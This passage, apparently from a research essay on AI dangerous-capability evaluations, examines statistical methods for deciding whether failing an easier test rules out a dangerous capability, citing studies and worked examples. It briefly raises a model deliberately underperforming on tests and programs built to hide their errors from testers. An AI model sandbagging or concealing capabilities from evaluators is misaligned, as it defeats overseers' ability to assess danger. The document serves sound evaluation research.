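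Agreement between rankings increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it (Kendall's τ, another measure of rank correlation, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues could also predict base models' rankings after fine-tuning fairly well from how accurately each model predicted ordinary text beforehand (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have created the agreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two maths benchmarks with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training examples.

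Someone who believes in the contingent world has two good replies. First, the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component after fine-tuning rises with pretraining compute. The single factor may therefore be compute, and the study doesn't show that models with equal compute would still rank consistently. Second, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark. Their result shows that a model that learns one task well tends to learn others well, but not that practice at one task improves performance on another. This tendency still matters for judging danger, because fine-tuning is one way to find out what a model can do.

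The strongest evidence that the correlations are contingent is how developers train their models. Epoch notes that developers invest heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if general ability were enough. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine the growing practice of including data relevant to a benchmark's task in a model's initial training. This is different from leaking the test questions, and they don't regard it as cheating. They argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because it had more of this training. Once every model had the same preparation, the apparent sudden emergence of abilities in larger models largely disappeared.

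Those who favour a common ability can reply that specialised training may generalise, a possibility Epoch acknowledges. A company might buy accounting data because that is the quickest way to improve its model at accounting, and find that the model also gets better at law. Developers' spending on specialised training shows that general ability isn't enough for the products they want, but not how much skill transfers between domains.

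### Testing models on something unusual

Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A common ability should help even with a task that no developer worked on. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

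*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to such a test. It adapts three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the combined score correlates at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected if the tests draw on a common ability. But the picture version of the pattern test correlates at only 0.09 with that average.

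Both figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, and 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation above 0.6. Also, although the pattern and card-sorting tests are unusual benchmarks, they date from the 1930s and 1940s, and the models' training data probably includes a great deal about them.

People in online forums have also argued about whether AI systems' abilities share a common factor at all. Sceptics point out that the abilities arrived in an order nobody expected. Computers mastered chess long before conversation, and early chatbots could write a good essay but not count the letters in a word. What each larger model could do repeatedly surprised researchers, which suggests that they had no general measure to predict it from.

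Others reply that a common factor requires less than this. Models that are better at one thing need only tend to be better at others, and a common factor predicts that many abilities will improve together. This seems right, but the sceptics are also right that a correlation among existing abilities doesn't show which ability will appear next.

A strong common factor could be bad for safety. If dangerous abilities depend on it, they may all arrive at about the same time, and evaluators would be less likely to see a moderately dangerous ability well before a very dangerous one. A close correlation makes a low score on an easier test more informative, but evaluators may also get less warning.

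### What to expect from a model trained in a new way

Suppose a developer builds a fairly small model and gives it far more reinforcement learning than any earlier model had. An evaluator wants to know whether the model's low score on a general test means it lacks a dangerous capability.

If scores rise together because of a common ability, a low score on the general test is still good evidence that the model is not good at the dangerous task. Any training that made the model good at that task would have had to strengthen the common ability, which would also have raised its score on the general test.

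If scores rise together mainly because of size or compute, the answer is less clear, because the new model gained its skills another way and the old correlations between tests may not apply to it. Its small size would be a particularly poor reason to skip the dangerous-capability test. The evaluator should at least use correlations among models of similar size and date.

If scores rise together because developers have been training many abilities separately, an evaluator would need to know what was in a particular model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Commercial demand keeps the scores of general-purpose products rising together, but it doesn't apply to a model built for the company's own use or for one specialised customer. A low general score would be weak evidence about any ability that the developer had trained directly.

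The evidence suggests that models' scores share a large common component, which partly reflects compute, and that other differences depend on what each developer chose to train. For a new kind of model, it seems safer to assume that abilities are separate until someone has tested several models of that kind, because an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed danger.

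## When having one capability implies having another

To rule out a stronger, dangerous capability (B) because a model lacks a weaker one (A), evaluators need to know how often B occurs without A. The correlation between tests of A and B doesn't measure this. It can be strong even though some models have B without A, and it can be weak even if no model does.

### Two groups of 40 models

Here are invented results for two pairs of capabilities, with 40 models for each pair. A violation is a model that has capability B but lacks capability A.

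| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 10 | 18 |
| Only A | 15 | 2 |
| Only B (violations) | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 15 | 18 |
| Correlation (phi) | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Models without A that have B | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no results. If the four counts from top to bottom are a, b, c and d, phi is (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (with A, without A, with B, without B). In case one, phi is 150 / √(25 × 15 × 10 × 30), or 0.45.

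An evaluator who relied on the correlation would prefer case two, where one in ten of the models that lack A has B, the dangerous capability. In case one, no model that lacks A has had B so far, although 15 models are too few to show that exceptions are very rare.

Phi is low in case one because A is much more common than B. Phi can reach 1 only if equal numbers of models have each capability. With 25 models that have A and 10 that have B, the highest possible value is 0.45, so the link in case one is as strong as those totals allow. This makes phi a poor guide for choosing an early-warning test, because evaluators want models to acquire A well before B, and a bigger gap lowers the highest possible phi.

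### Guttman's scale and Loevinger's H

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described a way to rank people by their yes-or-no answers. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes one question also passes every easier one. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) gives the example of a scale of mathematical ability that runs from counting to division. Five questions have 32 possible patterns of passes and failures, but a perfect scale allows only six. The total score therefore shows exactly which questions a person passed.

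Real data rarely fit perfectly. One way to measure the fit is to calculate the share of individual results that can be reproduced from the total scores. In case two the share is 95%, which is less impressive than it sounds because it would be 75% even if A and B were unrelated and each occurred in half the models.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger's coefficient H, from the 1940s, corrects for this by comparing the violations with the number that chance would produce:

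H = 1 − (observed violations / expected violations)

The expected number of violations is the number of models with B, times the number without A, divided by the total number of models. In case one this is 10 × 15 / 40 = 3.75, and there are no violations, so H is 1.0. In case two it is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10, and there are 2 violations, so H is 0.8. H therefore ranks the two cases in the opposite order from phi. H also shows the direction of a link. In case one, the reverse claim that A implies B has 15 violations where chance would produce 18.75, so its H is only 0.2.

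Rearranging the formula shows what H means for ruling out a danger:

chance of B in a model without A = (1 − H) × share of all models with B

In case two, the share of models without A that have B is 0.2 × 50% = 10%. Test designers conventionally call a scale strong when H is at least 0.5, but at 0.5, lacking A only halves the chance of having B. The formula also shows that a low violation rate may be due mainly to B being rare. If 4% of existing models have B and H is 0.5, only 2% of models without A will have B. If B later spreads to 60% of models and H stays the same, that share will rise to 30%.

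Researchers have begun to apply related measures to language-model benchmarks to find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer in the key. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measured how well a rising function of the results on one question could predict the results on another. On three AI benchmarks, this method ranked a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one 86% to 91% of the time. An evaluator who finds a violation should therefore check the questions before concluding that B doesn't require A. The new measure can't replace H, because for yes-or-no results it is the square of phi with a sign attached, which is the same in both directions.

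### Prerequisites that branch

A Guttman scale is too strict for many sets of skills. Algebra and geometry both build on arithmetic, for example, but a student can learn either one first. Knowledge space theory, which began with a paper by Doignon and Falmagne (1985), allows for either order. A person's "knowledge state" is the set of problems they can solve, and the theory describes which states are possible. Problem A is a prerequisite of problem B if every possible state that contains B also contains A.

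Suppose that coordinate geometry requires both algebra and geometry, each of which requires arithmetic. Of the 16 possible combinations of these four skills, only six respect the prerequisites:

- none of the skills
- arithmetic
- arithmetic and algebra
- arithmetic and geometry
- arithmetic, algebra and geometry
- all four skills

A Guttman scale would have to leave out either the third or the fourth of these.

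The theory also identifies the tasks that a learner could learn next without skipping a prerequisite. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026), which is about how well language models advise students, calls these tasks the "outer fringe". For a student who knows only arithmetic and algebra, the outer fringe contains geometry but not coordinate geometry. If language models followed a known set of prerequisites, a dangerous capability that a model lacked would be at least two steps away unless it was in the model's outer fringe.

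Doignon and Falmagne assume that if two states are possible, the state that combines them is possible too. This allows more than one route to the same ability. Suppose that breaking into a network requires either finding software flaws or tricking employees. Neither skill is then a prerequisite, because a model might be able to break in with only the other. An evaluator can rule out a break-in only if the model lacks both skills.

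Researchers can ask experts for the prerequisites or estimate them from people's answers. Answers are noisy, so later versions of the theory give each question two error rates. One is the chance of a slip, where someone who can solve the problem gets it wrong, and the other is the chance of a lucky guess. The probability of a particular set of answers is then:

P(answers) = sum over all possible states of [share of people in that state × P(answers given that state)]

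Each problem in a person's state contributes a factor of 1 − slip if the person answers it correctly and slip if not. Each problem outside the state contributes a factor of guess if the person answers it correctly and 1 − guess if not. Researchers choose the shares and error rates that make the observed answers most likely, then compare how well different sets of prerequisites fit.

Even small error rates matter. In case one, suppose that on each test, models with the capability fail 10% of the time and models without it pass by guessing 5% of the time. On average there will be 1.7 apparent violations, and H will fall from 1.0 to about 0.62, although B still never occurs without A. The statistical model can correct for this when estimating how A and B are related. But the correction doesn't help an evaluator who uses the test for A to decide whether to test for B. Of the ten models with B,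 an average of one will fail the test for A and so won't be tested for B.

### Whether language models follow human prerequisites

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) applied the theory to eight language models. They used 4,118 maths questions from the records of 18,066 students. They took 480 concepts, and the order in which those concepts build on each other, from New York State's teaching standards. A language model labelled the concepts in each question, and a manual check of 400 questions found 79% of the labels correct. One question counted as a prerequisite of another if every concept in it led to some concept in the other. The average question had about 16 prerequisites.

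The table shows results for four of the models and for the students. The middle column is the share of prerequisite questions answered correctly, counting only the prerequisites of questions that the model or student got right.

| | All questions correct | Prerequisites correct | Correct answers with every prerequisite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
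| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, but its figures depend heavily on the number of prerequisites. Someone who gets each prerequisite right 94% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right only about 37% of the time. When Cui and colleagues used only the questions with verified labels, which had about eight prerequisites each, the figures rose to 55.7% for the best model and 81.6% for the students.

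The first two columns are more informative. They would be equal if prerequisites made no difference and were as hard as the average question, and they are nearly equal for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting violations over pairs of questions instead of over models gives an H of roughly 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for Qwen3 80B and 0.69 for the students. On these figures, a model's failure on a prerequisite question is very weak evidence of whether it will fail the harder one.

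The comparison may favour the students, though. They attempted only some of the questions, so fewer prerequisites may have counted for each student. Able students also tend to get both a question and its prerequisites right, which would raise the figures for students as a group even if no question depended on another.

Cui and colleagues also asked whether the models can be ordered so that a stronger model answers nearly everything a weaker one can. Their measure, corrected for chance, is H with the roles of models and questions exchanged. It is only 0.38 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini, the slightly stronger of the two, misses about 9% of the questions that Claude gets right, compared with the 15% expected by chance. The openly available models overlap more, perhaps because they share training data.

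The questions known by weaker and stronger groups of students overlap almost perfectly, but each group contains several thousand people, and a question counts as known if more than half the group's answers are right. Averaging removes individual quirks that remain in a single model's results. A fairer comparison would use individual students or average each model's answers over many attempts.

These results are a good reason not to rule out a capability just because a model failed one easier question. They are less of a problem for a test with many questions, where slips partly cancel out. The results also come from school maths, where educators have worked out the prerequisites in detail, and nobody has done the same for attacking networks or making pathogens.

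### Ordering tasks by difficulty

Item response theory replaces the strict order of a Guttman scale with probabilities. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and a measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is the same for every question, this is in effect the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, as *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) sets out.

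Suppose an easy question has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and a model has ability 1. If *a* is 2, the model has an 88% chance on the easy question and a 12% chance on the hard one, and the chance that it passes the hard question but fails the easy one is 1.4%. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and the chance that it passes only the hard question is 14%. As *a* increases, the questions behave more like a Guttman scale.

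If questions are ordered by difficulty, an evaluator can estimate the chance of success on a hard task from results on easier ones, even without knowing whether the hard task uses the easier skills. Failures on easy questions lower the estimated ability, θ, which lowers the predicted chance of success on every harder question.

The method assumes that success depends on a single ability, θ, and that each question is equally difficult for all models with the same θ. It also assumes that once θ is known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Knowing that capability A is easier than B isn't enough to infer that a model with B also has A. If 25 of 40 models have A, 10 have B, and the two are unrelated, about four models will have B without A.

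If A is a real prerequisite for B, the last of these assumptions fails, because a model without A can't do B whatever its general ability. So if models that can do B but not A are clearly rarer than the formula predicts from general ability, A may be a prerequisite and not just something that models with B usually have. Similar wording or shared training data could also make them rarer, so concluding that B depends on A would still require an explanation of how B is done.

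### What people find easy

Evaluators who choose an "easier" test by judgement usually rely on what people find easy. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives some reason to doubt that the same tasks are easier for language models. It found a single large factor in models' scores, but that factor concerns which models do better than others, not which tasks are easiest for them.

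The same work compared its ten models with 11 people on several versions of the box-search and card-sorting tests. People largely agreed on which versions were harder: the median correlation between two people's orderings was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) matched the human order about as well as people matched each other. The correlation with the human order was near zero or negative for the other eight models.

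This evidence is weaker than it looks. The people scored higher on every version of the box search (0.84 to 0.96) than on any version of the card sorting (0.74 to 0.82), but the two tests have different scoring formulas. A model that read pictures badly could score lower on the box search than on the card sorting, and so appear to reverse the human order, even if it scored lower on the harder version of each test.

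Reading pictures was a large part of the problem. When people could see a record of their earlier moves, they scored 0.98 on the box search. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. An evaluator who gave GPT-5 only the picture version might have wrongly concluded that it was poor at tracking which boxes it had opened.

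The pattern-completion test shows a similar reversal, with people doing better on pictures and models generally doing better on text. People get about 81% of the picture puzzles right, according to an earlier study, but nine people who tried the text version got only about 44%.

### Several abilities instead of one

The ECI's single score per model becomes hard to defend once people are placed on the same scale. Most people score nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both people and models.

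A 2026 reanalysis of the ECI therefore uses four abilities and treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. The expected score on a benchmark is:

score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Here S is the same S-shaped curve as before, c is the score from guessing, and each a is the weight of one ability on that benchmark. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

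As of late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on the science axis. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average adults but behind experts, and on agent tasks they had roughly reached the level of skilled generalists. The benchmarks that define the science axis include the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. So a low score on abstract puzzles would be a poor reason to assume that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

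The four-ability version predicts held-out scores much better than a single ability does, but its details are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, about six per test-taker. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists in every ability, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were still below average adults on abstract puzzles.

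The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It therefore can't represent a prerequisite, since nothing can make up for lacking one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not settle on an answer. With so few scores per model, this isn't evidence that prerequisites don't exist. But it means the four-ability index can't show that weakness in one ability rules out success on a task that also draws on the others.

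### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a different approach, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which rates what each task requires instead of inferring abilities from differences between models. Its 18 scales cover such things as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. A language model rates each question using a written guide, which defines levels 0 to 5 on each scale and leaves room above 5 for more demanding tasks. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the collection of rated questions contains 16,108 from 20 benchmarks.

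The next step is to give a model the rated questions and measure how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. The results form a profile of the model's abilities and are also used to train a statistical predictor of which combinations of demands the model can handle. The predictor needs only a new task's ratings to predict whether the model would succeed, so the model doesn't have to attempt the task.

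The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, argues that this avoids a weakness of factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that every model in a sample has or that none has. That weakness matters for dangerous capabilities that no model yet has. The team also objects that the ECI's scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, whereas a written definition of a level stays the same. That seems right, but a fixed definition is useful only if the person or model applying it rates new kinds of task correctly.

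ADeLe Team tested the method's predictor on 15 models, measuring how often it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictor scores between 0.78 and 0.88 across models. On tasks left out of its training, it scores between 0.73, for a small Llama model, and 0.85, for GPT-4o. Its predicted probabilities on these unfamiliar tasks differ from the actual success rates by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.075 for a language model trained to make the same predictions.

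Even 0.85 is modest for ruling out a danger. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an evaluator who wanted to miss only 1% of the tasks a model can do could rule out only about a fifth of those it can't. The rest would still need testing. The published results also come from text questions and from models no newer than early 2025, and ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Whether the ratings predict success at tasks such as a long network attack remains to be tested.

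## How much confidence a failed easier test gives

A new model that fails the test for the weaker capability (A) may still have the dangerous one (B). The chance that it does depends on how often models with B fail the test for A, how often models without B fail it, and how common B is among models of this kind.

### From a failed test to a probability

Suppose 5% of models with B fail the test for A, some because they lack A and others because of weak elicitation or bad luck. Suppose also that 60% of models without B fail the test, and that 5% of models like the new one have B. Of 10,000 such models, 500 have B, and 25 of those fail. The other 9,500 lack B, and 5,700 of those fail. So 25 of the 5,725 models that fail, or about 0.4%, have B.

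Now suppose half of such models have B, and the two failure rates stay the same. Of 10,000 models, 250 with B and 3,000 without it fail. The chance that a model that fails has B is then 250 in 3,250, or 7.7%.

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Let b be the share of such models that have B, m the share of models with B that fail the test (the miss rate), and f the share of models without B that fail it. The chance that a model has B and fails is mb, and the chance that it lacks B and fails is f(1 − b). Every model that fails belongs to one of these groups, so:

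P(B, given a failed test) = mb / (mb + f(1 − b))

Writing the rule with odds separates what the test contributes from what the evaluator believed beforehand:

odds of B after the failure = odds of B before it × m / f

In the example, m/f is 0.05/0.60, so a failure divides the odds that a model has B by 12. Odds of 1:19 become 1:228, and even odds become 1:12. If 80% of such models have B, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:3, which still leaves a 25% chance that the model has B.

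The same failed test therefore gives less assurance that B is absent as models improve and B becomes more common. The test probably also becomes less informative, because more of the models without B pass it as they improve. If f falls from 60% to 10% while m stays at 5%, a failure only halves the odds that a model has B. If half of these models have B, one in three of those that fail would have it.

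*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the odds form of the rule to tests that look for harmful outputs and find none. If a method gets harmful outputs from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of acceptable ones, finding none is no evidence either way. To measure the miss rate, evaluators need a positive control, a model they know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Even a measured miss rate may be too low, because the new model might deliberately underperform when the control did not.

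A failure that divides the odds by 12 is evidence of absence. Taken literally, then, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Burden (2024) quotes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* when discussing red teams that find nothing, is wrong here. But Burden is right that finding nothing doesn't imply there is nothing to find. We also can't tell how strong the evidence is without estimates of both failure rates.

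The hardest number to estimate is b. Burden points out that there are few state-of-the-art models, because training one is expensive, and that it is unclear whether they form a population that supports inferences. A developer's newest model is also likely to be more capable than most earlier ones, so the share of earlier models with B is probably too low an estimate of b. It seems sensible to repeat the calculation with several values of b and see whether the decision changes.

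### Cut-offs and safety margins

Whether a 0.4% or a 7.7% chance of B is low enough to skip the test for B depends on how bad it would be to miss B. Suppose a miss is L times as bad as a needless test. Kaur's rule for deciding whether to release a model, applied to this choice, is to skip the test only if the odds of B are below 1 to L. If L is 100, odds of 1 to 228 (0.4%) are low enough, but odds of 1 to 12 (7.7%) are not. If L is 100 and failing the easier test divides the odds of B by 12, skipping is justified only while fewer than about 11% of such models have B. If L is 1,000, the limit is about 1%.

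An evaluator who finds the risk too high can lower the cut-off. Suppose that scores on the test for A follow two bell curves, one for models with B and one for models without it, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a pass mark of 60 produces the failure rates in the example. The average score is then about 76 for models with B and 57 for models without it. With a safety margin of 5 or 10 points, only models scoring below 55 or 50 would skip the costly test. The table shows the result for 1,000 models, half of which have B.

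| Cut-off | Models with B that skip the costly test | Models without B that take it | Chance of B in a model that skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 200 | 7.7% |
| 55 | 8 | 299 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 386 | 1.8% |

Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 55 prevents 17 misses but adds 99 needless tests, or about six for each miss prevented. Lowering it from 55 to 50 prevents six more misses, at about 15 needless tests each. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless test, the best cut-off would be about 43, and only about 7% of the models without B would then avoid the harder test. When a capability is catastrophic and half of such models have it, an easier test of this quality therefore avoids very little testing.

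People will disagree about L. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about the threshold for deciding which companies and systems need an audit. Some people would rather put up with burdensome audits of harmless systems, and others would rather risk leaving a dangerous one unexamined. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should define and agree on capability thresholds when they design a test, and should test both at the critical level and within a margin of it. Agreeing on the cut-off early matters here because someone who has already seen a model's score can choose a cut-off just above it.

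A margin should also allow for mistakes in the testing itself. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must quantify a safety margin that accounts for earlier gaps or limitations in their evaluations. The bell curves in the example leave out such mistakes. They also describe the lowest-scoring models with B, which are the rarest and matter most for the cut-off.

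### Confidence limits when there are no exceptions

The miss rates so far are invented. Real ones would have to come from models people have already tested, and there are few of these.

In one of the earlier two-by-two tables, 15 models lacked A and none of them had B. If the true share of such models with B is p, the chance of seeing none in 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is 5% when p is 18%. The data therefore allow a true share of up to 18% at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives 20%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the basic warning, made in 1983, that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that there is no risk.

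The 18% limit applies only while B stays about as common as it was among those models. The Bayesian calculation requires the miss rate, which can be measured only on models that have B. The same table had ten of them, all of which had A. Even if the test for A is always accurate, ten models without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. If half of such models have B, a miss rate of 26% instead of 5% raises the chance of B after a failed test from 7.7% to 30%.

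To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 models with B, all of which passed the test for A. Showing that it is below 0.4%, the rate that a 10-point margin gives in the example, would take more than 700. For most dangerous capabilities there will be far fewer such models, so a claim that a margin makes misses very rare usually depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

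These limits also assume that each model is an independent observation. Suppose the 15 models without A are three fine-tuned versions of each of five base models. If versions of the same base model always gave the same result, there would be only five independent observations, and the limit would rise from 18% to 45%.

When the results within a family are similar but not identical, statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 15 models count as about 7.5, and the limit is roughly a third. Kaur uses this correction for test prompts written from the same template and warns that it is only an approximation in a calculation like this one. The same problem arises with models, and nobody knows ρ for most capabilities.

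### Many attempts by one model

The arithmetic is the same for repeated attempts by a single model. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20 more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies an exact method for calculating such limits to language models, notes that the lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful outputs. So a model that fails 20 times may be completely unable to do the task, or it may succeed often enough to matter a great deal to an attacker.

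Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts. Kaur considers the odds that a model's rate of harmful outputs is p rather than half of p. Dividing those odds by 100 takes 915 harmless outputs if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%. Kaur's examples use single prompts, which are easy to repeat. If each attempt is a long network attack or a laboratory trial, even 915 attempts are not feasible.

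Published scores of 0% are often hard to interpret because developers count different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares an OpenAI result that counts repeated attempts at one task, an Anthropic result that counts tasks with 30 attempts allowed at each, and a Gemini result that counts tasks with 5 to 30 attempts at each, depending on complexity. Failing 20 tasks once each and failing one task 20 times both score 0%, but only the second puts an upper limit of 14% on the success rate for a particular task.

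The meaning of zero successes on a task with several stages also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of two Gemini models on a four-stage task. The original testers ran each model ten times on each stage, starting from a prepared position at the beginning of that stage. Both models failed every unguided run.

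Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculate how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of finishing all four stages might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at one stage counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the model keeps the stages it has passed, the limit from the same record is only 10.

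The difference is so large because ten failures per stage are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every stage. At that rate, a model that loses its progress when it fails has about a 1 in 16,600 chance, from any one start, of getting the four successes in a row it needs. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them.

Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that success rates measured from the prepared positions are at least as high as those in real use, whatever the model has done before. They also depend on the model being unable to skip a stage or take another route. The test doesn't check either assumption. To see how the first could fail, suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing each of two stages. If the chances are independent, it passes both 1% of the time.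 But if success at both stages depends entirely on one hidden factor, such as whether the user has found a prompt that works, it passes both 10% of the time.

### A capability that no model has shown

If no model has yet shown B, a miss rate can't be calculated from past data. Suppose an evaluator has tested 40 models, 15 of which lack A, and none of the 40 has B. There are no violations, because a violation is a model that has B but lacks A. The results would be the same whether all future models with B turned out to have A or none did. Loevinger's H is also undefined, because its formula divides by the expected number of violations, which is zero.

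The results from the 40 models imply, at 95% confidence, that at most about 7% of models like them had B. This limit does not constrain m, and it is a poor guide to b for a new model more capable than all 40. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of what experiments can show about how a neural network computes, proves a general version of this problem. If a rival explanation would produce exactly the same data, more data of that kind cannot justify ruling it out.

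Evaluators would most like to rely on an easier test before any model is known to have B, because they want to catch the first model that does. But without such a model, they can't measure how often models with B fail the easier test. They could study a milder form of B that some models do have, such as breaking into a poorly defended network, and assume that the same miss rate holds for the full version. That assumption would need support from an argument about how someone would carry out B.

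### What finite tests can establish

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) gives a more general account of when an argument of this kind is necessary. It defines a capability over a whole family of tasks and examines what an evaluator can conclude after trying some of them, which differs greatly between claims about averages and claims about every task.

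For averages, the results are fairly encouraging. Suppose that an evaluator wants to know a model's average score in many settings, each of which uses a different half of one question bank. The evaluator can draw questions at random from the whole bank and, for each setting, count the results from its half double and ignore the rest. One sample then serves every setting. More generally, the number of questions needed to estimate k averages to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, is at most a constant times:

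(1 + V) × log(k/δ) / ε²

V measures how far the settings differ from the best common set of questions, and is at most 1 in the example. The number of settings enters only through its logarithm. If the settings have no questions in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately.

However, an average is not enough to rule out a dangerous capability when one success could do great harm. An evaluator would then want to show that the model fails at every version of the dangerous task under every prompt. This is mathematically the same as showing that a program makes no errors on any input, which Wu and colleagues study.

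Their proof hides a small block of errors among a huge number of inputs. For example, a program might have about a million possible inputs and give the right answer on all but 201 consecutive ones. An evaluator who doesn't know where the block is and tries 1,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of missing it, in which case the results would be identical to a perfect program's. Wu and colleagues show that, for large enough problems, no choice of tests avoids this difficulty unless the number of tests is an appreciable fraction of the total number of inputs divided by the block size. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help.

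The theorem covers every program up to a certain size, including ones built to hide their errors. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for the kinds of network used in language models but haven't proved it. Trained models may well be more regular than the worst program of their size, and ordinary tests would then be more informative than the theorem suggests. But this regularity is an assumption that test results alone don't establish. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous behaviour that appears only in conditions the tests barely sample.

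Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function takes a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. If a program computes some parity function but uses the wrong positions, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all strings. Ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. The tests work because the evaluator already knows that the program computes some parity function, so the program cannot be wrong on only a few strings.

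A prerequisite for B could provide a similar link between tasks that evaluators have tried and tasks they haven't, because a model that lacks the prerequisite can't do any version of B, including those nobody has thought to test. The theory doesn't show which dangerous capabilities have such prerequisites.

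## Arguments from necessary steps

An argument that a dangerous capability requires an easier one can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases.

### The inability argument

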